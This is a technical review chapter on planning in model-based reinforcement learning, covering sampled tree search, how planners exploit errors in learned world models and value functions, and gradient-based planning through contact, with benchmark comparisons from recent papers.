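### Tree search over sampled actions

A tree search can also handle continuous actions if it considers only a few of them at each node. Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*. Their agent, Sampled MuZero, draws K actions from its policy whenever it adds a node to the tree. At that node, the search then chooses only among these K actions, so it can visit each one repeatedly and keep visit counts as usual.

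The sampling requires a change to the pUCT rule, which normally favours actions with a high prior probability. Suppose a policy gives two actions probabilities of 80% and 20%. Ten samples would typically contain the first action eight times and the second twice, so the sample already reflects the policy. Multiplying these frequencies by the probabilities would count the policy twice and change the ratio from 4:1 to 16:1. Sampled MuZero therefore replaces the prior P(s, a) with

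P̂(s, a) ∝ (frequency of a in the sample / probability of sampling a) × P(s, a)

If the samples come from the policy itself, the last two factors cancel and only the frequency remains. When the actions are continuous and each appears once, every sampled action gets the same prior, 1/K. The policy still guides the search because it determines which actions enter the tree.

Hubert and colleagues trained agents with different numbers of samples:

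| Task | Possible actions | Samples per node | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 362 | 15 to 100 | 50 samples came close to searching all moves |
| Ms. Pacman | 18 | 2 or 3 | 2 were too few; 3 came close to searching all actions |
| Humanoid Run | 21 continuous components | 3 to 40 | 3 were enough to learn well; no clear gain above 10 |

Three samples are enough for an action with 21 components because the search only has to identify the better of a few candidates at each decision, even if none is excellent. Training then makes similar actions more likely in future, and these small improvements add up over millions of decisions. CEM makes the same kind of improvement, but it completes several rounds within a single decision.

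Each agent used the same number of samples during training, so the table doesn't show what a trained agent would gain from more samples at deployment. The Go and Ms. Pacman results also come from one training run per setting.

With its standard 20 samples and 50 simulations, Sampled MuZero also controlled a humanoid with 56 action components. It beat previously published results on these tasks with less than a tenth of the interaction. For most of the control tasks, the policy chose each component from seven fixed settings. A version with continuous actions performed similarly on almost all the tasks Hubert and colleagues tested, but was harder to train.

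Sampled MuZero performed much worse when the control problem became harder. On a benchmark that adds complications such as delays and missing observations, it scored 289 on the easy version of the Humanoid task, while the best alternative scored 103. On the hard version, it and all the other agents scored about 1.

### Comparing trees with sampling planners

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) further reduces the computation needed for tree search, using 16 sampled actions and 32 simulations per decision for continuous control. Some of the 16 actions come from the policy and others from a wider version of its bell curve, so the search can discover actions that the policy rarely chooses. The search then repeatedly drops the weaker half of the candidates so that the most promising ones get more simulations. Deeper in the tree, it samples fewer actions, all from the policy, which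 leaves more simulations for looking further ahead.

If this search uses the true value of each action and draws many samples, the action it chooses is guaranteed to be at least as good as the policy's average action, because the best of many samples can't be worse than their average. With 16 samples and learned values, the guarantee is only approximate.

In tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, this search did better with eight simulations than Sampled MuZero's search did with 50. More simulations helped on difficult tasks such as making a four-legged robot walk. In these comparisons, too, the search differed during training as well as afterwards.

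Wang, Liu and colleagues also compared their agent with TD-MPC2 on 20 DMControl tasks, with little training data and direct access to quantities such as joint positions. EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 723 and TD-MPC2 had 741. The tree search predicted 32 latent states per decision, while TD-MPC2's planner predicted 9,216, or 288 times as many. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

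| Task | EfficientZero V2 | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup Sparse | 795 | 421 |
| Pendulum Swingup | 825 | 520 |
| Quadruped Walk | 926 | 854 |
| Walker Run | 657 | 781 |
| Quadruped Run | 511 | 742 |
| Finger Turn Easy | 311 | 793 |

TD-MPC2 scored higher on 12 of the 20 tasks. The differences can't be attributed to the planners alone, because the agents also train their policies and value functions differently. For example, only EfficientZero V2's policy learns from its search. Still, the near-equal averages show that an agent can control many simulated bodies well without evaluating thousands of predictions per decision.

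The 20 tasks in the EfficientZero V2 comparison don't include the Dog or the Humanoid, and the largest action has 12 components. In 2025, Wang, Guo and colleagues still regarded planners like TD-MPC2's as superior to tree search for continuous control. BMPC kept such a planner and adopted the training method that tree-search agents had used. Its largest gains were on the Dog and the Humanoid.

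## How search exploits errors in the model

Model exploitation can occur even if the model is right on average, because the highest-scoring plan is more likely to be one whose return the model overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for decision analysis in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and it applies to any search over predicted returns.

### The selection bias

Each score is the plan's true value plus an error. Suppose that all plans are equally good and that the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The plan with the highest score is then the one with the largest error. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average amount by which its score is too high:

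overrating = σ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

This does no harm if the plans really are equally good. But if one plan is better than the others, the search can miss it when the model overestimates any of the others. The last column of the table assumes that one plan's true value is higher than each of the others' by σ.

| Plans compared | Overrating of the winner if all are equal | Chance that a plan better by σ wins |
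|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 34% |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 8% |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 2% |

The bias is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler report that with three options, the winner's score is too high by 0.85σ if the true values are equal, 0.54σ if they are σ apart, and 0.21σ if they are 2σ apart.

A larger search can still find better plans. If true values vary as much as the errors do, on average half of the best-scoring plan's lead over the average plan is real. The true value of the best-scoring plan is then 1.1σ above average in a search of 10 plans and 2.3σ above average in a search of 1,000. With selection bias alone, a larger search therefore still improves the chosen plan, but with diminishing returns. A longer search does harm only if the errors are larger among the plans it reaches later, or very large for a few plans.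 Both are plausible, since He and colleagues found that MuZero's model was least accurate for action sequences the agent rarely chose.

The overrating is smaller when the plans' errors are positively correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, part of the error is common to all plans. That part raises or lowers every score equally, so it can't change which plan is chosen, and the overrating falls to σ√(1−ρ) × m(N). With ρ = 0.9, the overrating for 1,000 plans is about 1.0σ instead of 3.2σ.

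In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) executed 128 of a planner's final candidates in a simulator from each of many starting states. Between 35% and 83% of the variance in the models' cost errors came from error shared by every candidate in a state, which doesn't change how the candidates rank. This helps explain why a more accurate model may not lead to better plans. Further training cut the squared prediction error by 23% on both a block-pushing task and a task with a robot arm and a cube. It closed 57% of the gap between choosing with the model and choosing with the true outcomes in the first task, but only 8% in the second, where most of the improvement was in errors that didn't affect the ranking.

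Correlated errors are more harmful when only similar plans share them. The elites in CEM often resemble each other, so if the model overrates one, it probably overrates the others too. Averaging them doesn't remove the shared error, and CEM samples more plans like them in the next round.

### Ranking error and search error

Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, distinguish two reasons why a planner can return a poor plan. In a ranking error, the model gives a higher score to a plan that is worse in the real environment. In a search error, the planner fails to find a plan that the model would have scored higher than the one returned.

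Suppose there are three possible plans:

| Plan | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 9 |

A small search that samples only A and B selects B. A larger search also finds C and selects it. This removes the search error but lowers the true return from 8 to 5, because the model ranks the three plans in the reverse of their true order.

Drawing more samples or running more rounds reduces only search error. Correcting the model's ranking of plans requires information from the environment. *SAFER* (2026), on planning for self-driving cars, similarly shows mathematically that, with enough samples, the remaining loss depends only on the model's errors for the chosen plan and the truly best plan.

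A learned model will probably rank some policies wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when their order is reversed in the true environment. It proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The proof doesn't show that a planner will find these reversals or that they will do much harm. The paper also derives a "safe horizon" within which a weaker guarantee holds, one that tolerates small errors.

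In CEM, the model's ranking determines both the final plan and where the next round samples. An early ranking error can therefore cause search error, because the planner may stop sampling near good plans that the model would have scored well.

Cai and colleagues tested this on two simulated bodies, Walker and Cheetah, with six independently trained models for each. CEM planned 15 steps ahead, with 256 candidates and 32 elites in each of four rounds. From every saved starting state, Cai and colleagues ran two versions of the search with the same first set of candidates. One version chose its first elites by predicted cost, as usual. For the other, they executed all 256 candidates in the simulator and kept the 32 with the lowest true cost. After that, both versions used the same learned model and matching random samples.

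Replacing that one elite set lowered the average true cost of the final plan in all 12 units, including six that had played no part in choosing the type of model for the test. The reduction averaged 0.33 on Walker and 0.77 on Cheetah, where 1 is the spread between the best and worst tenths of the first candidates.

The experiment shows that early mistakes can persist, but it doesn't provide a usable planner, because a real robot can't try 256 plans and then return to its starting state. In related tests of four types of model, including this one, the models ranked two plans in the right order about 50% of the time on Walker and 52% on Cheetah by the last round, which is close to chance. The replacement would probably help less with a more accurate model.

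Reducing search error alone had mixed results. Cai and colleagues added a step to CEM to further improve plans as scored by the model, and tested it on 52 trained TD-MPC2 agents. The predicted score improved for 51 of them. Real returns rose substantially in a group of ten agents, nearly all controlling the Dog or Humanoid, and hardly changed on average in the other 42.

### When a longer search gives worse plans

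Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the harm by executing CEM's current plan after every round. On Wall, where an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, DINO-WM's plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, so the later plans were better according to the model.

The effect varied widely across the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

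The steep decline on Wall came from an error in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, so the model underestimated how far an action would move it, and the planner chose actions that were too large. After the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions, success after 30 rounds rose to 82%. But a data error doesn't explain every case. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, success fell from 68% to 64%, although few of the planned actions left the range of the training data.

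The growing errors are visible in the candidate plans. On Wall, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans was also present in their true costs after 10 rounds, but only 44% was after 20 rounds. The predicted cost also barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones, because the search had made it low for both.

### Errors in the value function

A search can also exploit errors in the value function, and TD-MPC2's short plans depend heavily on this function. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found very large overestimates of value in TD-MPC2 and traced them to its training data.

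In TD-MPC2, the planner chooses the actions recorded in the training data, but the value function estimates the return from following the policy network. Each training target therefore includes the estimated value of the action that the network would take next. If the planner rarely takes that action, the data contain little evidence of its true value. An agent that acted directly from the network would try an overrated action, get a lower return than predicted and correct the estimate. The planner tends to choose a better action, so the overestimate remains and spreads to the values of earlier states.

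Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of states with two endings. An agent that starts on the left can see a reward of 10 one step ahead, so it always goes there. It never visits the other ending, so it never corrects its estimate of that ending's value, which is too high. When the agent later starts on the right, it follows this estimate to the worse ending.

To measure the overestimates, Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average return of its policy network over 100 episodes:

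| Task | Overestimate |
|---|---|
| Hopper Stand (4 action components) | 15% |
| Dog Trot | 231% |
| HumanoidBench Slide (61 components) | 746% |
| HumanoidBench Run (61 components) | 2,159% |

In the last task, the estimated return was almost 23 times the real return. A low real return inflates these percentages, but the estimates did not get closer to the real returns as training continued.

TD-M(PC)² leaves the planner alone and changes how the policy network learns. The network maximises the average of

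Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) + β log μ(a | s)

where π is the network's policy and μ is the distribution from which the planner drew its action. The first term favours actions with a high estimated value, the second keeps some randomness, and the third favours actions that the planner was likely to take. The value function then has to evaluate fewer actions that are missing from the data. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and needs no extra computation.

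On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid robot tasks, the average return was more than double TD-MPC2's. On the Dog and Humanoid tasks in DMControl, the overall gain was small, but three Dog tasks improved clearly. In tests on two tasks, a network that only imitated the planner did almost as well, which agrees with the BMPC results of Wang, Guo and colleagues.

Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, extended TD-M(PC)² with three changes and called the result PL-MPC:

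- The value function learns from up to three recorded rewards at a time instead of one, so its targets depend less on its own estimates.
- The planner lowers the value at the end of a plan when several value networks disagree about it.
- The policy network imitates the planner's actions more strongly if they came from an episode with a high return.

In the second change, the planner subtracts a fraction of the standard deviation of the networks' estimates. The fraction is a quarter when the networks' disagreement is at its recent average and approaches a half when the disagreement is much higher.

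The table compares average returns on six of the 13 HumanoidBench tasks. TD-MPC2 trained for two million steps and the others for three million.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 891 | 651 | 922 | 911 |
| Slide | 210 | 498 | 902 | 910 |
| Run | 196 | 358 | 852 | 658 |
| Sit Hard | 744 | 576 | 821 | 635 |
| Hurdle | 86 | 165 | 199 | 466 |
| Balance Hard | 102 | 104 | 98 | 387 |

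PL-MPC had a higher average than TD-M(PC)² on eight of the 13 tasks and a lower one on five. Its largest gains, on Hurdle and Balance Hard, are uncertain because results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of 200 and 255. The agent completed each of these tasks in only 19% of test episodes. Without the disagreement penalty, the averages fell to 296 on Hurdle and 206 on Balance Hard, and the agent never completed either task. But removing the multi-step targets raised the average on Hurdle to 530, so using all three changes together doesn't always give the highest average.

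Boyalakuntla and colleagues also trained both methods in simulation to fit a wrench over a nut, then tested them on a real robot arm. PL-MPC succeeded in 23 of 31 trials with the nut size used in training, compared with 19 for TD-M(PC)². With two new sizes, it succeeded in 17 of 30 trials, compared with 14. These differences favour PL-MPC but are too small to be conclusive, especially as the test used only one trained agent per method.

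### Remedies and their costs

Using several models is one of the oldest remedies. PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains an ensemble of models that predict probabilities for the next state, and uses all of them to evaluate CEM's action sequences. A plan that scores well only because of one model's mistake then loses some of its advantage. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, averaging M models leaves an error variance of

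σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

The first term doesn't shrink, however many models the planner uses. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues found that copies of a model trained with different random seeds share most of their errors. On one block-pushing task, the correlation between their errors on the best plans was about 0.8. At that correlation, using three models instead of one would reduce the standard deviation of the error by only 7%, and using an unlimited number would reduce it by 11%.

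On that task, using three models together raised success from 89.6% to 92.0%. A single model with three times as many samples succeeded 89.3% of the time, so the gain came from combining models rather than from searching more. Across nine comparisons chosen in advance, the average gain was only half a percentage point. Using three models also made planning slower. On Wall, one planning call took 74 seconds with three models and 24 seconds with one.

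The planner can also penalise plans for which several models make different predictions. In tests by Tian and colleagues, doing this with five models raised the success rate of a single plan on Wall from 39% to 61%. But models trained on the same faulty data can make the same wrong predictions, so Tian and colleagues devised a different penalty. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total action that would lead from one to the other. If this estimate doesn't match the planned actions, the plan gets a worse score.

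They tested this "round-trip check" and several simpler remedies, using DINO-WM on Wall and LeWorldModel on the other two tasks:

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, one plan after 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Search stopped early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| CEM with replanning, no check | 88% | 70% | 85% |

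The check added at most 3.1% to planning time, but it can worsen results where the planner already works well. In one block-pushing test with another model, the success rate fell from 67% to 52%.

Keeping plans near the policy prior avoids unfamiliar actions. The breadth-first search whose performance collapsed in experiments by Hamrick and colleagues lacked this safeguard. But a planner constrained this way may also miss actions that really are better. Lin and colleagues argue that constraining the planner harms exploration, so TD-M(PC)² constrains the policy network instead.

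A short horizon reduces the effect of model errors but increases that of value errors. In the performance bound that Lin and colleagues use, the value function's error is multiplied by 2γᴴ/(1 − γᴴ), where H is the horizon. With γ = 0.99, this factor is about 65 for three steps and 19 for ten. The best horizon therefore depends on whether the model or the value function is more accurate. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) measured how far the predicted returns of executed plans exceeded the returns received. The excess was about 2.1 with a horizon of 10 steps and 2.5 with 30. Most of the excess was already present at 10 steps, and the paper attributes it to a value function trained to be optimistic. The 10-step figure also covers a wider set of models, so the horizon may not explain the whole difference.

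Frequent replanning also helps. In the replanning test on Wall, the first plan succeeded 54% of the time, and a second plan raised the total to 88%. That test also stopped each search after 10 rounds, before the plans got worse. But each new plan requires another search, and replanning can't undo an irreversible mistake. A new plan may also repeat an earlier mistake if the model makes the same error in the new state.

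These remedies limit the damage from ranking errors without correcting the model. Agrawal and colleagues instead obtain the true outcomes of action sequences that the planner proposes, add them to the training data, and train the model further. This makes the model more accurate for the kinds of plans that the search tends to choose. However, the method requires a simulator or more time on the real system, and the model needs further training whenever the planner finds new errors.

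## Contact, discontinuity and gradients through the model

CEM and MPPI use a model only to score action sequences. If the model is a neural network, a planner can also compute its derivatives, which measure how the prediction would change if an action changed slightly. Gradient-based planning uses these derivatives to improve a sequence directly. This can reduce the number of samples per decision by thousands, but the planner then depends on the accuracy of the model's derivatives as well as its predictions.

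Physical control often combines continuous actions, discontinuous dynamics and misleading derivatives, but each can occur without the others. A freely swinging pendulum has continuous actions and smooth dynamics, while chess has abrupt changes but discrete actions. Derivatives can mislead even when there is no contact and the model's predictions are accurate. Suppose the true next position equals the action a, and a model predicts a + 0.01 sin(1000a). The prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000a), which ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative for almost half of all actions. A planner that follows this slope will often move the wrong way, but the ripple will have little effect on a planner that compares samples, provided the samples differ by much more than 0.01.

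### A hand and a block

Suppose a hand moves a distance a towards a block that lies across a gap g. The block moves by

displacement = max(0, a − g)

If the hand stops short of the block, the derivative of the block's final position with respect to the hand's movement is zero, because moving slightly further still doesn't touch the block. Once the hand reaches the block, the derivative is 1. Gradient descent therefore can't improve a starting movement that is too short to reach the block.

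One remedy, called randomised smoothing, is to add random noise to the action and average over many samples. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the planned movement ends one unit short of the block. About 16% of the samples reach the block and have a derivative of 1, and the rest have a derivative of 0, so the average derivative is about 0.16. This is also the rate at which the average displacement rises as the planned movement gets longer, so it gives the right direction even though the derivative at the planned action is zero.

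This fails if the outcome jumps. Suppose instead that the hand has to press a switch, and the outcome is 1 if it reaches the switch and 0 if it doesn't. When the planned movement is one unit short, the average outcome is 0.16, and it rises by 0.24 per unit of extra movement. But every sample has a derivative of zero, so the average derivative is zero however many samples the planner draws.

The planner can still estimate the slope from the outcomes alone by multiplying each sample's outcome by its noise and averaging the products. The samples that press the switch have an average noise of 1.53, so the estimate is 0.16 × 1.53, or about 0.24.

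| One unit short of contact | Pushing the block | Pressing the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| True slope of the average outcome | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Average of the samples' derivatives | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average estimate from outcomes | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Estimates that average derivatives are called first-order, and those that use only outcomes are called zeroth-order.

### Bias and variance

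*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) analyses this difference for physics simulators that can compute exact derivatives. It proves that first-order estimates are correct on average if the dynamics are continuous with bounded slopes and the cost is smooth. Zeroth-order estimates are correct on average even if the dynamics jump.

Derivatives have an advantage in that they usually vary less from sample to sample than outcomes do. In the block example, the variance is 0.13 for a single first-order estimate and 0.37 for a zeroth-order one, so the planner needs almost three times as many samples to get the same precision from outcomes. Suh and colleagues derive a bound on the variance of zeroth-order estimates that grows with the number of action components and the length of the plan, but doesn't depend on how steep the dynamics are.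 The variance of first-order estimates does depend on steepness, and contact can make the dynamics very steep.

Many simulators replace a jump with a steep but continuous change. If the switch goes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, the slope there is 100. First-order estimates are then correct on average, but only about one sample in 400 lands on the slope. In 78% of batches of 100 samples, none does. Every derivative in such a batch is zero, so the estimate is wrong even though the samples show no variance. If exactly one sample lands on the slope, the estimate is 1, about four times too large. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. It is dangerous because low variance within a batch makes a bad estimate look reliable.

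First-order and zeroth-order gradient estimates have been compared on small simulated tasks. In one, a block had to push another to a target. First-order estimates did better when the contact acted like a soft spring, and zeroth-order estimates did better when the spring was 100 times stiffer. In another task, a thrown ball had to clear a wall, and the first-order method got stuck where the slope was zero. In a third, a ball had to hit a pivoting bar to transfer as much momentum as possible. The first-order method kept increasing the momentum until the ball missed the bar.

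Derivatives can also be unreliable without contact. The derivative of a final state with respect to an early action is a product of the derivatives at every step in between, so it can grow or shrink exponentially. In a chaotic double pendulum, Suh and colleagues found that first-order estimates varied more than zeroth-order ones once the plan was long enough. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) reports that contact adds further errors that get worse on long trajectories.

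### How much the bias matters in practice

In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments and asked whether bias or variance is the main obstacle. They confirmed the bias in tasks with explicit jumps, such as the ball and wall. They then tested three standard simulated control tasks and made the contacts 10 times stiffer for the four-legged Ant and 50 times stiffer for the one-legged Hopper.

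On these tasks, a method that looks for signs of bias did no better than simply weighting the two kinds of estimate by their variances:

weight on the first-order estimate = V₀ / (V₀ + V₁)

where V₀ and V₁ are the variances of the zeroth-order and first-order estimates. For the block, this puts 73% of the weight on the derivatives. The best results came from calculating a separate weight for each time step and action component. Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance was the larger problem on these tasks.

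*∇PO* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion for a much more complex body, a simulated humanoid robot that learns to imitate 40 recordings of human movement. The paper describes contact derivatives as "heavy-tailed, not biased". In one batch of 131,072 samples, 99.9% were well behaved, but a single derivative was 2.2 billion times larger than the median. A common safeguard shrinks the whole batch when its total gets too large, so one such outlier reduces all the useful derivatives to almost nothing. ∇PO instead limits each sample's derivative to three times the median. With this change, exact derivatives through contact gave faster learning per update than any alternative tested.

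That description fits a simulator whose contacts are steep rather than discontinuous, and it depends on most samples having useful derivatives. In the switch example the median derivative is zero, so the same limit would remove the few informative samples. Vanishing derivatives were also a problem for ∇PO. For a task in which the humanoid pushes a box, the researchers added an artificial derivative that draws the robot towards the box before contact, without changing the simulated motion. The final error in the box's position fell from 4.6 to 3.8 centimetres.

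Both studies used derivatives to train policies, so they could average over very many situations. A planner has to improve one action sequence from one state, often starting from a single guess, so a zero or misleading derivative harms it more.

### Planning by gradient descent

A gradient-based planner repeats four steps:

1. Start with a guess for the whole action sequence.
2. Run the sequence through the model and compute the cost of the predicted result.
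3. Work backwards through the predictions to find the derivative of the cost with respect to every action.
4. Change each action slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, then return to the second step.

Suppose an agent at position 0 has two steps to reach position 3. Each action adds to the position, and the cost is the squared distance from the final position to the goal. With both actions at zero, the cost is 9 and its derivative with respect to each action is −6. A gradient update with a step size of 0.1 raises both actions to 0.6, which moves the predicted final position to 1.2 and lowers the cost to 3.24. A second update raises both actions to 0.96 and lowers the cost to 1.17.

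Agrawal and colleagues planned this way with DINO-WM, using the distance to the goal image's features as the cost. For each plan of five actions, their gradient planner made 100 updates, while CEM ran 30 rounds with 300 sequences each. The gradient planner therefore made 500 forward predictions, plus the backward passes, while CEM made 45,000 forward predictions.

To measure how far the planner was misled, they executed its plans in the simulator and calculated

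model-simulator gap = true distance to the goal − predicted distance to the goal

A large positive gap means the plan is worse than the model predicts. In a maze task, gradient descent steadily lowered the predicted distance but not the true one, so the gap kept growing. CEM had almost no gap with the same model. The model was good enough for CEM, which only compares scores, so the problem lay in combining this model with gradients.

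### More data or a smoother model

Agrawal and colleagues considered two explanations and tested a remedy for each. Gradient descent might lead the model into states missing from its training data, or the predicted cost might be so uneven that the planner gets trapped in bad local minima.

For the missing states, they trained the model further on the true outcomes of the planner's own action sequences, the remedy described in the previous section. For the uneven cost, they used adversarial world modelling, which trains the model on deliberately unhelpful inputs. For each recorded state z, action a and next state z′, it solves

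minimise over the model: the largest ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

where f is the model and δ_z and δ_a are changes limited to a small range. In practice, a single gradient step finds changes that increase the error, and the model then learns to predict z′ in spite of them. This takes about twice as many backward passes as ordinary training and needs no simulator.

The table shows success rates in percent for the first four tasks and a similarity score out of 100 for the two tasks with deformable material. Each figure is an average over 50 trials.

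| Task | Gradients, original model | Gradients, trained on planner's rollouts | Gradients, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher (a two-joint arm) | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |
| Granular (pushing particles) | 74 | not tested | 79 | 80 |
| Rope | 18 | not tested | 39 | 39 |

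Training on the planner's rollouts helped only in the maze, and even there it didn't match CEM. It didn't close the gap between model and simulator or make the predicted cost noticeably smoother, probably because training on the correct outcomes of more action sequences improves the model's predictions for those sequences but does little to constrain its slopes between them. For example, the rippled model at the start of this section would fit almost any data set to within 0.01.

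Adversarial training limits the slopes directly by training the model to give almost the same prediction when its inputs change slightly. It smoothed the predicted cost on Push-T and reduced the gap between the model and the simulator. The clearest evidence that contact was not the only obstacle comes from Reacher, where the task is only to move an arm to a target. Adversarial training still raised success there by 34 points, more than on any other task.

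The experiments leave some doubt about how much the adversarial changes contribute. On the Wall task, Agrawal and colleagues varied the size of the changes and found no consistent effect until the changes to the state became large, when success could drop considerably. The sizes they tested included zero, which means further training on the original data, so part of the gain on that task may come from the extra training. They also ran CEM only with the original model on these six tasks, so we can't tell from the table whether the smoother model would help CEM too. Its six-point lead in the maze corresponds to three trials.

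Gradient planning more clearly saved time, taking about a tenth as long as CEM. On Push-T with one A100 graphics processor, it took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to optimise a plan, depending on the number of updates, while CEM took between a few minutes and more than half an hour. The advantage may grow with the number of action components. In a test on recordings of human movement, with 48 components per action, CEM did worse on the longest plans than gradient planning with either model. Even so, several seconds per plan is too slow for most robots, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test the method on a robot.

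### Treating intermediate states as variables

Exponentially growing or shrinking derivatives make long plans hard for gradient descent. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, avoid this with a planner called GRASP, which guesses the intermediate states as well as the actions. With the start s₀ fixed and the last state s_T set to the goal, the basic objective is

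minimise Σₜ ‖F(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖²

where F is the model. The states don't have to follow from each other at first. The planner gradually adjusts them and the actions until each action leads from one state to the next. The model can check all the steps at once, since each check needs only a guessed state and an action.

This could also help with contact. In the block example, an intermediate state might place the hand against the block, where the derivative with respect to the next action is 1 instead of 0. But the guessed states can form impossible routes, such as a straight line through a wall. GRASP therefore adds random noise to the states during the search, which helps them move away from such routes.

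A harder problem is that the planner can exploit the model's response to the states. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal and changed them very slightly. With no action at all, the model then predicted that the next state would be the goal. An optimiser that can adjust the states will find such changes instead of a real route. GRASP blocks this by treating each state as a constant when it is an input to the model, so that derivatives flow only through the actions:

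loss = Σₜ ‖F(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖² + c Σₜ ‖F(s̄ₜ, aₜ) − goal‖²

The bar marks the states held constant in the derivative, and c is a positive constant. The second sum pulls every predicted step towards the goal. Without it, the states tend to settle around wherever the current actions lead. Psenka and colleagues proved that no loss can leave out the model's state derivatives completely and still guarantee that its best solutions follow the model. GRASP therefore follows every 100 of its own updates with a few updates of ordinary gradient descent through the whole plan.

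They tested the planner on Push-T with 500 trials per setting. Each cell gives the success rate and the median time for successful plans.

| Steps in the plan | CEM | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4%, 35 s | 51.0%, 18 s | 59.0%, 9 s |
| 50 | 30.2%, 96 s | 37.6%, 76 s | 43.4%, 15 s |
| 60 | 7.2%, 83 s | 16.4%, 147 s | 26.2%, 49 s |
| 70 | 7.8%, 156 s | 12.0%, 103 s | 16.0%, 80 s |
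| 80 | 2.8%, 132 s | 6.4%, 161 s | 10.4%, 59 s |

GRASP was faster than both alternatives at all these lengths and succeeded most often from 50 steps on, although every method failed on most of the longest plans. At 30 steps, it succeeded about as often as CEM (75.2% against 76.0%) in less than half the time. Removing the periodic updates through the whole plan cut success at 40 steps from 59% to 1.6%. Letting derivatives flow through the states lowered it only to 46.6%, and removing the noise lowered it to 54.8%.

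Psenka and colleagues counted a plan as successful if it reached the goal in the learned model, and did not execute the plans in the simulator. Their results show that GRASP searches the model better than CEM does on long plans, but a plan that exploits an error in the model would also count as a success. Agrawal and colleagues had found this kind of failure with gradient descent on models of the same type, so GRASP's success rates in the real task could be considerably lower.

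### Gradient steps or more samples

A planner can also use samples to find promising sequences and gradients to refine them. Cai and colleagues added this gradient refinement to CEM for 52 trained TD-MPC2 agents, which cover 32 simulated tasks. They compared how it affected returns in the simulator with the effect of using the same amount of computation for extra samples.

Both planners ran four rounds of CEM with a horizon of three steps. In each round, one planner drew 248 sequences, while the other drew 192, copied the best eight and improved each copy with two gradient steps. Cai and colleagues counted a gradient step as three evaluations of a sequence, so each planner had a budget of 993 evaluations per decision. They tuned the initial spread of the samples for both planners and the size of the gradient steps.

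Before this comparison, they had set apart the ten agents for which refinement improved the predicted score most. On these, gradient refinement raised the average return by 67.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31.9 to 103.6. The maximum return on these tasks is about 1,000. On the other 42 agents, the average gain was 0.2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 3.4. Individual results varied more than these averages suggest:

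| Agent | Extra samples | Gradient refinement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog Run (largest gain) | 599 | 762 | +163 |
| Humanoid Run | 490 | 616 | +126 |
| Quadruped Run | 946 | 954 | +8 |
| Cheetah Run | 869 | 849 | −20 |
| Hopper Hop | 456 | 415 | −41 |

Nine of the ten agents in the high-gain group control the Dog or the Humanoid, where sampling probably leaves the most for gradients to improve. The tenth, a swimming fish, gained only 0.5 points. The Dog and the Humanoid run, walk and stand on the ground, which shows that contact doesn't prevent gradients from helping. The short horizon probably makes this easier, because derivatives pass through only three predicted steps before they reach the value function.

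Gradients, like extra samples, reduce only search error, and Hopper Hop shows that better candidates don't always lead to better control. In an earlier test, gradient steps improved its candidate sequences in the simulator more than random changes of the same size did. But refinement barely changed the estimated value of the actions the planner finally chose. In the final comparison with published figures, one of the two Hopper Hop agents gained 16 points and the other lost 41.

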